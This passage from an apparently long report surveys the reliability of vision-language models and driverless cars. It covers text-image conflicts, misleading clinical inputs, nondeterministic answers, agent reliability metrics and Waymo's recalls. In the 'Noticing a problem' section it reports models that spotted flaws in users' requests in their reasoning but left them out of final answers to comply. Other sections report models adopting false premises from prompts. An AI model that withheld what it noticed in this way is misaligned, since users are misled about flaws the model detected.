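| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 88% | 84% |

LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on photographs fell from 79% to 29% when the accompanying text contradicted the image, while Claude Sonnet's hardly changed. Deng and colleagues call this pattern "blind faith in text" and suggest it arises because models train on far more text alone than text paired with images. Instructions to focus on the image helped little, but further training on examples with accurate, false and irrelevant text reduced the bias.

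These models are now old, and other experiments found different preferences. In Hua and colleagues' tests, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision favoured the picture even when asked for the caption. Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025), in *Mixed Signals*, found that models favoured text on simple questions and moved towards images on complex ones. Depending on the model and task, the balance ranged from 57 points in favour of the image to 74 points in favour of the text. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) points out that part of the apparent preference for text may be a preference for a position in the prompt.

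Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer one rule that accounts for much of this variation. They gave four small open models 2,765 questions in which a passage supported one answer and an image another. They then blurred the images and replaced words in the passages at random, each in several steps. The models' preferences shifted smoothly towards the less damaged source, as the statistical ideal requires. This formula predicted them well:

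s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π₀

Here s is the model's preference, in log-odds, for the text's answer over the image's. The term π₀ is the preference from the question alone, and e_T and e_V are the changes that the text and the image each make to it when presented alone. The weights β_T and β_V would both equal one for a calibrated observer that treats the two sources as independent. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in Gemma 3, on combinations of damage that Barua and colleagues had not used to fit the weights.

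Two of the models, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, weighted text only 56% to 68% as heavily as images, but they could still follow the text because a passage that states an answer outright is stronger evidence than a picture the model has to interpret. For Qwen3.5-4B, the text supplied 1.4 times as much evidence as the image on documents and 2.9 times as much on real-world scenes. After weighting, the text had 0.95 times the image's influence on documents, where the model leaned towards the image, and 1.94 times on scenes, where it leaned towards the text. The rule also fits an observation in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) that models stop correcting a false object count in the prompt as the number of objects rises, presumably because a crowded picture gives weaker evidence of the count.

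Like the average of camera and lidar readings, the formula adds up the evidence without allowing for the possibility that one source is false. When Barua and colleagues added a term that let each source change the influence of the other, the fit improved by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But their test measured only the balance between two answers, so it can't show whether a model would have reported the conflict if given the chance.

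### Misleading clinical information

*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) ran a similar test on chest X-rays with ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each of 240 cases, a radiologist confirmed the true finding and chose a plausible false one. The models had to pick one of 12 labels, first from the X-ray alone and then with an extra input that was either reliable or misleading. The table counts only cases that a model got right from the X-ray alone, and averages the results across models.

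| Extra input | Answers lost, reliable version | Answers lost, misleading version | Lost answers that matched the false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the examination | 31% | 46% | 64% |
| Earlier report | 28% | 61% | 65% |
| Preliminary note | 13% | 78% | 85% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29% | 36% | 18% |
| Arrow on the film | 42% | 62% | 17% |

Misleading text moved the models towards a particular wrong answer, whereas misleading images mostly scattered their answers. Even reliable inputs overturned many correct answers, so some of the losses reflect general instability. The models lost 65 more points with a misleading preliminary note than with a reliable one, but only 14 more with a misleading reason for the examination than with a reliable one. The reliable note came from the current report and so contained the answer, which widened the gap for notes.

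The models were also poor at reading the films. Their accuracy from the film alone ranged from 8% to 36%, and random guessing would score 8%, so some of the correct answers they abandoned were probably lucky guesses. Under precision weighting, a model this weak should rely heavily on a colleague's note. The results therefore show that an error in a note is likely to pass into the model's answer, but they don't prove that the models weighed the evidence badly. In a pilot test, GPT-5.5 switched less often when the prompt alerted it to possible conflicts.

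The brain-imaging model Neuro-VL shows that much greater resistance is possible. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026, *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*) trained it on nearly a million MRI and CT studies from the University of Michigan's health system. Early versions tended to agree with false assumptions in a question, so the researchers paired questions written for one patient's scan with another patient's scan and trained the model to correct the mistaken premise and describe what the scan showed.

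Neuro-VL and GPT-5.4 were tested on 246 brain MRI studies that showed either a glioma, a type of tumour, or an infarct, an area of tissue killed by a blocked blood supply. When the prompt contained a wrong diagnosis instead of the correct one, Neuro-VL's success rate fell from 95.1% to 90.2%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 99.6% to 44.5%. When the prompt gave a wrong location, Neuro-VL's rate fell from 100% to 91.5%, and GPT-5.4's fell to 57.7%. On 320 normal studies, GPT-5.4 avoided inventing a serious abnormality 88% of the time after a neutral question, but only 51% of the time when the question assumed a disease in a particular place. Neuro-VL stayed above 95% with both types of question.

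GPT-5.4's score of 99.6% when the prompt included the correct diagnosis is weak evidence that it can read scans, because a model can score well by repeating that diagnosis. Its score of 44.5% when the prompt included a wrong diagnosis is more informative. GPT-5.4 did better, scoring 70% to 86%, when the prompt instead included suggestive background information, such as misleading symptoms.

The comparison can't show how much of Neuro-VL's advantage came from the correction training, because the model is also much better at reading brain scans. Barua and colleagues' rule predicts that stronger visual evidence would by itself make false text less influential. The study used past cases and a model trained to resist this kind of error. The model has yet to be tested on false premises that arise in other ways in a busy hospital.

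### Noticing a problem without being asked

Users seldom warn a system that their request contains a mistake. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 654 requests that looked reasonable but didn't fit the accompanying image. Some asked about an object that wasn't there, and others relied on a web page, slide or poster that contradicted itself. OpenAI's o3 pointed out 28% of the missing objects and 25% of the contradictions, while GPT-4o pointed out 44% and 32% respectively.

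When asked directly, o3 was right about whether the object was present 96% of the time and recognised 75% of the contradictions. Yan and colleagues conclude that strong models have the necessary skill but suppress it to comply with the user. That explanation fits o3 better than GPT-4o, which recognised only 29% of the contradictions when asked directly. The direct questions are also a weak test of skill because every request in a category had the same flaw, so the correct answer was always the same. InternVL2.5-8B scored 92% on missing objects and 3% on contradictions, which is roughly what a model would score by almost always answering "no".

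The models' written reasoning gives better support for the idea of suppression. GPT-4o mentioned the flaw in its written reasoning in 41% of cases but in only 18% of its final answers. Requiring a clarifying question before any answer raised both models' success rates to about 95%. When the question was optional, o3 asked one only 14% of the time. But every request in the test was flawed, so the test didn't measure how many needless questions the rule would produce, and a doctor who had to answer one for every scan would soon stop reading them.

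Detecting a mismatched medical image was harder still for older models. In *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025), Claude 3.5 detected 35% of the mismatches between clinical text and image, and GPT-4o detected 9%.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

Driverless-car companies disagree about whether a car should have sensors that can contradict each other. Tesla relies on cameras, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, once called lidar a fool's errand (Carscoops, *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand, Waymo’s CEO Says Good Luck*, 2026). Musk argues that if lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras, the car has to choose between them, which adds risk. The concern is real, because with the false lidar return above, a system that averaged the readings would have done worse than the camera alone. Extra sensors also cost money and need precise alignment, and people manage to drive mainly by sight.

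According to the French report *Musk a qualifié le lidar de « quête vaine »*, Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov argues that camera-only systems reach their safety limits well before they are good enough to operate without a driver. The case for redundancy is that cameras, lidar and radar have different weaknesses. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera without affecting radar. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo also disputes Tesla's strategy, using the term "false summit" for the gradual improvement of driver assistance into full self-driving.

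Each argument is partly right. Suppose a detector misses 1% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of clear scenes. If a car has two such detectors with independent errors and brakes when either reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.01% of obstacles, but its false alarms rise to about 2%. If it brakes only when both report one, false alarms fall to 0.01% and misses rise to about 2%. This is Musk's dilemma, since two sensors can't settle a disagreement by majority. If the car has a third independent detector and brakes when at least two report an obstacle, both error rates fall to about 0.03%.

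Real sensors share some causes of failure, so the benefit of using several will be smaller than if they failed independently. Even so, removing lidar leaves the camera's errors in place and takes away one way to detect them. The argument for several sensors is therefore stronger in principle, provided the system checks for conflicts between their readings instead of just averaging them.

The road evidence is less decisive. Waymo's fleet has driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, which shows that a system can manage disagreements between sensors in daily service, although Waymo has had safety recalls despite the extra sensors. This record doesn't show that cameras alone can never be good enough. The two companies also differ in their software, maps, training data and areas of operation, so a difference in crash rates wouldn't isolate the effect of lidar.

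Comparisons of particular accidents are even weaker. In October 2026, Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" while promoting a Tesla update for detecting animals at night (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash*). A count of animals hit means little without the miles driven, and a car may hit an animal it detected because it had no room to stop. A better test would be to train the same system with and without lidar, run both versions on the same drives, and compare their missed obstacles and false alarms.

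### Lost sensors and missing records

A sensor that stops working causes less trouble than one that gives false readings, provided the system knows it has stopped. In the example above, losing the lidar raises the standard deviation of the distance estimate from 0.97 m to 4 m. A car that keeps a margin of two standard deviations then needs about 8 m instead of 2 m, so it should slow down. A network trained only on complete data may instead treat a blank lidar input as an empty road.

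The usual remedy is modality dropout, which blanks out inputs at random during training so that the network learns to work with whatever remains. This also counters modality competition, because the network can't always depend on the input it learned first. Zhao and colleagues used a related method to train Neuro-VL to compare scans over time, replacing the earlier images with a written report in some examples.

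Dropout reduces training on complete inputs, which the system will usually receive in use. If a system has four inputs and training drops each one 20% of the time, only 41% of the examples are complete (0.8⁴). Severe losses are also rare in training, since each input appears alone in only 0.6% of examples. A higher dropout rate provides more training on missing inputs but makes complete examples rarer. The same network must also handle 15 possible combinations of inputs, which can reduce its accuracy when nothing is missing.

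Partial failures remain largely unsolved. A dirty lens, a frozen video frame or a misaligned lidar still supplies data, so training a network on blank inputs may not prepare it for these faults. For example, Ahmed and colleagues' model learned to reject blank images but still accepted 92% of wrong ones.

Models can also describe inputs they never received, even when they have the rest of the examination. Early versions of Neuro-VL reported findings from types of MRI scan that were not in the study. Zhao and colleagues trained the model to begin each response by listing the scans it had received, which made its statements about the scans more faithful. Doctors can also check such a list easily.

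Hospital records are harder because values are seldom missing at random. Suppose doctors order a certain blood test mainly when they suspect a severe infection. A model can learn that patients without a result tend to be healthier, which is useful until the laboratory's analyser breaks down. The sickest patients then have no result either, and the model underestimates their risk. Random dropout would reduce this error, but it would also discard a useful clue when the analyser is working. Recording whether a test was never ordered or its result is unavailable would let the model treat the two cases differently, but it would need enough examples of each to learn from, and laboratory breakdowns are rare.

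## Different answers to the same case

A hospital can send the same X-ray and note to the same model twice and get two different reports. If one describes a collapsed lung and the other rules it out, one of them is wrong, and the patient's treatment may depend on which one the doctor receives.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model builds its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every candidate token i a score, zᵢ, and converts the scores into probabilities:

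pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. Suppose a model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 60% and "fluid" 40% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the split becomes 69% to 31%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "pneumonia" approaches 100%. Setting the temperature to zero therefore removes sampling as a source of variation.

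Rounding can lead a model to give different answers to the same case. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference like this can determine which one the model picks. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so one different token can change the rest of a report.

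Rounding would give the same result every time if the order of addition never changed. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the changes in order to server load. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch and, for speed, splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. One patient's report can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The lab sent a large open text model, Qwen3-235B, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

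After the lab rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. With this change, 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how an open-source server adopted the same approach. A hospital that runs its own model can use this approach, but one that calls a commercial model over the internet depends on the provider to adopt it.

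Getting the same answer to the same case also depends on the provider keeping the model unchanged. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) warn in *Same Evidence, Different Answer* that companies can update a model without announcing it or changing its version name. Adjusting the temperature does not prevent this, and the change persists, so a hospital's test results from May may come from a different model than the one it uses in June. Rerunning a fixed set of old cases every week would reveal a large change.

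Setting the temperature to zero therefore doesn't remove the variation caused by rounding, server load and silent updates. Many strong models don't offer that setting. When Paruchuri and colleagues ran their tests, the reasoning models from Anthropic and OpenAI rejected any request to set the temperature.

### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

Rabanser and colleagues turned their four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

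| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Actions, by type | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| Consistency | Actions, by order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost and time vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
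| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy after changes to data formats and tool names, relative to normal |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy on rephrased instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and outcome, subtracted from 1 |
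| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations were when the agent did break a rule |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

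All the agents had low outcome consistency. Agents that could complete a task often failed it on another run. They chose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their costs on GAIA were hard to predict.

The study tested sensitivity to wording by having GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's customer service tasks leave few valid actions to choose from, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA research question can start a completely different web search. Surprisingly, the models handled simulated tool failures well. The wording metric may be too lenient, because it compares average accuracy before and after rephrasing. If rephrasing makes ten tasks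 fail and ten others succeed, the score is still a perfect 1.

To measure calibration and discrimination, the researchers asked each agent after every task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, although every model was still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A model that states 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which tasks it got wrong. Even on τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence scores that were somewhat useful for identifying failures.

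Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Some GAIA questions come with images, but both benchmarks mainly test agents that work in text, so these results are only indirect evidence about decisions made from images.

### What the consistency score rewards

The formula for outcome consistency is short:

C = (1/N) Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

N is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64, on that task. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, the minimum, while one that always fails scores 1 because its result never varies.

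The consistency score therefore needs to be read alongside a measure of success. The score is 0.64 at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, but the chance of five successes in a row is about 59% (0.9⁵) in the first case and one in 100,000 in the second.

The formula can give two agents with 60% accuracy very different scores. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores 0.04, and it would complete only about 8% of tasks five times in a row. As with System A, the stable agent is easier to manage once someone has found where it fails.

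Five runs are too few to measure p precisely, which inflates the scores. An agent with a true success rate of 50% will rarely split its runs evenly, and can't with five, so it scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. At a true rate of 90%, the average is 0.71 instead of 0.64. The low scores that Rabanser and colleagues found are, if anything, slightly too high.

### Repeated runs on medical images

*ClinSeekAgent* (2026) tested this more directly in medicine by running GPT-5.6 Sol five times with identical settings on 989 questions about chest X-rays and intensive-care patients. When the model searched the patient's records and images for evidence itself, its overall F1 score stayed between 61.9 and 62.9, but its score varied between runs on 29.5% of the questions. Gains on some questions offset losses on others, so the average showed almost none of this variation.

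Giving the model preselected evidence helped only slightly, and scores still varied on 26.6% of questions. On a separate set that used only written records, scores varied on 19% of questions when the model searched for evidence itself. Images may make answers less stable, though the two sets also contain different kinds of questions.

Longer reasoning can add variation because each extra step is another point where a model's answers can diverge. In *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash was 8.8% less consistent over three rounds of medical image questions when it reasoned before answering. ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL was 0.8% less consistent. These runs used a temperature of 0.8, so much of the variation probably came from sampling. Rabanser and colleagues, however, found that reasoning models were generally more reliable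 in agent tasks.

### Reordered and reworded questions

Paruchuri and colleagues tested whether changing only the order of the evidence changed the answers of 18 models on 12 datasets. They presented each question in six orders and counted a flip if the answer was not the same in all six. On average, reordering several images flipped the models' answers on 24% of questions, reordering the answer options on 36%, and reordering a mix of text and images on 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most stable, at 13% across all types of reordering, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 17%. Google's medical model MedGemma flipped on 37% of questions in its larger version and 49% in its smaller one.

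Some of those flips would have happened even if the input had stayed the same. On a set of medical questions with several images each, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 10% when the researchers reordered the images, and on 3% when they sent the same input six times at temperature zero. For the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 14% and 10%, so most of its apparent sensitivity to order may be ordinary run-to-run variation. Few other studies of this kind make this comparison, so their flip rates are hard to interpret.

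Reordering the answer options changed answers more often when the question included a picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 29% of mathematics problems with figures, compared with 10% and 6% on two sets of text questions. Asking the model to restate the evidence in a standard form before answering reduced the rate of changed answers from 30% to 18% on written medical evidence, but had no effect on the problems with figures.

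Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions, as with the five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. Shuffling the answer options in *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark of questions with images, changed accuracy by only a third of a percentage point, but this does not show that individual answers were stable.

A model's answer can also change with the wording of the question. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked three open models for the colour of an object in eight equivalent ways, and on average a model gave the same answer to all eight for 82% of pictures. A larger model, InternVL-26B, was less stable. Its answers followed the picture rather than what it had learned in training 55% to 57% of the time when the question began "Can you tell me" or "Describe", and more than 76% of the time with the other phrasings, a difference that a doctor would have no reason to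 expect.

### A few pixels, blur and compression

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, made barely noticeable changes to photographs. Asked whether a picture showed two monarch butterflies, an open model answered "yes", but it answered "no" after the picture was moved two pixels to the left. The table gives the share of pictures for which two commercial models changed their answer at least once.

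| Change to the picture | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift of up to 16 pixels | 19% | 17% |
| Cropping or padding of up to 16 pixels per side | 18% | 17% |
| Shrinking to 90% of the original size | 8% | 6% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees either way | 15% | 16% |

Any single shift changed only 7% or 8% of answers. The higher figures come from trying several shifts on each picture, which gives the answer more chances to change. Some of the changes under rotation are legitimate, because the right answer to a question such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?" can depend on the picture's orientation. Small shifts probably change answers because the encoder divides an image into fixed patches, and moving the image puts edges and fine details into different patches. Both models are now old, but two X-rays rarely line up to within a few pixels, so the test is worth repeating on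 any model a hospital plans to use.

Blur and noise are different because they remove information. Some loss of accuracy is therefore unavoidable, but how quickly it grows matters. In *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had to operate household devices from images, and succeeded 55% of the time with clean images, 51% with heavily compressed ones and 39% with strongly blurred ones. The much newer GPT-6.1 Sol is also affected. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested it in November 2026 on pictures that contradict prior expectations. Its answers matched the picture 90% of the time when the image was clean, 76% when it was blurred and 79% when it was noisy. The statistically ideal way to combine evidence is to rely more on prior expectations when the picture is poor, so doing this is a fault only if the answer sounds as certain as it would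 with a clean picture.

The most accurate model on clean images can lose the most accuracy on poor ones. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify the font, size, style and colour of printed text. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on clean images, but its score fell 17 points when the images were blurred and 10 when they were compressed, while the score of the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B hardly changed. *Reading ≠ Seeing* describes this as a trade-off between capability and fragility. I am cautious about that interpretation, because Qwen3-VL-8B was not far above chance on everything except colour, and a model close to guessing has little accuracy to lose.

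Even compression that people can't see may affect which model scores best. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) reports results for test images saved at several JPEG quality levels that look alike to people. The ranking of models shifted considerably on one visual test, while only one pair of models swapped places on a more knowledge-based test. A buyer who uses a visual benchmark to choose between two closely matched systems may be choosing based on how the test images were compressed.

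Ordinary photographs are often much worse than any of these test images. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) found that blur cut the odds of a correct product caption by 94% for the best model it tested, one of OpenAI's GPT models. A cut of that size would lower a model's accuracy from 95% on clear photographs to about 54% on blurred ones.

### Would a more capable model solve the problem?

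Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy, even if a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, because accuracy guarantees high consistency only when it is nearly perfect. For an average accuracy a, the outcome consistency score can't fall below (2a − 1)². Accuracy of 99% guarantees a score of at least 0.96, but 90% guarantees only 0.64, and 75% only 0.25. At the accuracy levels common on hard tasks, two models with the same accuracy can therefore differ widely in consistency.

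Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection only for models close to perfect. Over the 24 months of releases they studied, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run. Another possible explanation is that a weak model that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score for it. The researchers suspect that this accounts for some high scores on the hardest tasks.

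The results of Paruchuri and colleagues give the objection more support. Across their 18 models, the ranking by ability was almost exactly the reverse of the ranking by flip rate, with a correlation of −0.95. Part of that correlation is built in, since they estimated ability from the same answers. The range of models was also very wide, from one with 0.8 billion parameters that flipped on 62% of questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which flipped on 13%. Still, the better models clearly changed their answers less often.

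Greater capability therefore helps, probably more than the 24-month trend suggests, but separate testing is still needed. A hospital can't tell from a model's accuracy how often a second run would change the report, and accuracy on clean images in a standard order is a poor guide to accuracy on blurred or reordered ones. More capable models have come out since both studies, and they would need the same tests.

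### When a vote helps

Variation between runs can also be useful as a sign that an answer is doubtful, and it allows a vote, in which the software runs the same case several times and keeps the most common answer.

On a yes-or-no question, a majority vote across repeated runs helps only if the model is right more than half the time on that particular case. If each independent run has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of three runs is right only 35% of the time. A model's average accuracy doesn't show whether voting will improve it. Suppose a model is always right on 80% of cases, has an 80% chance of being right on another 10%, and has a 20% chance on the last 10%. Its average accuracy is 90%. A three-run vote raises accuracy on the middle group to about 90% and lowers it on the last group to about 10%, so the average stays at exactly 90%.

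Voting has produced only small gains in practice. When Paruchuri and colleagues tried it with the two Gemini models, accuracy rose from 62.9% with a single answer to 64.8% with a vote of three and 64.0% with a vote of six. In *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026), a study of text tasks, a vote over ten runs beat a single run in only 14 of 64 comparisons, and the average gain was below 0.3 percentage points. The models in that study gave much the same answer every time, so voting could change little.

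Voting cannot correct a systematic error. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) gave eight open models misleading questions about video and sound, asking each question three times with the answer options in a different order each time. Between 75% and 95% of the questions got no correct answer in any order. Combining different models may not help much either, because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, as Rabanser and colleagues point out.

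Voting doesn't work well for some outputs. Three radiology reports may differ in a dozen details, and taking the majority on each detail could produce a report that contradicts itself. If a driving model plans to pass an obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in another, averaging the two paths would steer the car into the obstacle. Voting also has to happen before the system acts, so it can't help once a robot has dropped a vial.

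## Unfamiliar conditions, rare events and uneven skill

A model that is consistently accurate in one hospital can fail in another where the patients are older and the scanner is a different make. This is an example of distribution shift, in which the cases a model is used on differ from those it was trained or tested on.

### An average over one mix of cases

A test's error rate is a weighted average over kinds of case:

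error = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

Each w is the share of cases of one kind, and each e is the system's error rate on that kind. The test set determines the shares during testing, but they usually change when the system goes into use.

Suppose a driving system misjudges 2% of ordinary scenes and 60% of scenes in which a police officer directs traffic. If officers appear in 1% of test scenes, the measured error rate is 2.6% (0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 60%). The company then expands to the streets around a stadium, where officers appear in 10% of scenes. The error rate there is 7.8% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 60%), three times as high, although the software is unchanged. Scenes with officers now account for 77% of errors, up from 23%.

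The test gave little warning of this. Only ten of the 1,000 test scenes included an officer, and six errors in those ten scenes are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 26% to 88%. If the test set had contained no officers, the measured error rate would have been only 2%.

A company that knows the error rate for each kind of scene can work out the overall rate for a new district before moving there. That calculation will be wrong if the rates for each kind change, as they may when a new scanner makes the same fracture look different. It also leaves out any kind of case that nobody thought to list.

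### Waymo's school buses and closed lanes

Waymo's recalls in 2025 and 2026 are a well-documented example, because US carmakers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. For a driverless car, a recall is usually a software update.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars broke this rule. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classed a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, so the car drove on while the lights were still flashing.

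After Waymo altered one component, another received inputs that led it to the wrong decision, even though school buses hadn't changed. Updating one part of a system can therefore cause a distribution shift in the inputs to another, and test results from before the update may no longer hold.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

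Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after a fix. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

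Neither side's figure shows whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix. If there had been ten incidents in those two months and 11 in the following year, most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen by about 80%. Waymo's count could make the fix look more effective than it was, because a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. But the later incidents show that some cause remained or a new one had appeared.

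Waymo's problems in freeway construction zones followed a similar course. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-dividing cones into lanes under construction. Waymo stopped freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to issue a recall.

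The June update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned zones in advance and give more remote help to cars that had entered one. Cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

Waymo's next recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

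On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's from the state's freeways. Its spokesperson called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective measures, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market.

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other concerns police and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. This second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for it on 6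 November.

| Date | Action | Subject | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | NHTSA investigation | Stopped school buses | 2,000 (estimate) |
| December 2025 | Recall 25E084 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 |
| June 2026 | Recall 26E035 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | NHTSA recall query | Whether the school-bus fix worked | 2,895 |
| November 2026 | Two recalls | Closed freeway lanes; traffic directed by hand | 4,488 |

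The counts differ partly because each action covers different cars. The June recall, for instance, applied only to cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. For the last row, The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871 vehicles. That is the June figure, which the report probably reused. Rivers takes 4,488 from the recall documents, which cover both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system.

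### Why one fix doesn't cover the variants

Human drivers know that a "ramp closed" sign, a line of cones and a patrol car weaving across the lanes all mean the road ahead is closed, but driving software processes them as different patterns of objects and movements. After an incident, engineers collect examples that mainly show the pattern that caused it, so a network trained on them may learn little about the others.

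The number of variants grows quickly as conditions combine. Suppose closures have five kinds of marking, and a car can enter them in three ways: from a ramp, from a neighbouring lane, or by already being in a lane when it closes. With four combinations of light and weather and three densities of traffic, there are 180 kinds of scene. The 13 events in Phoenix and the Bay Area can include at most 13 of these.

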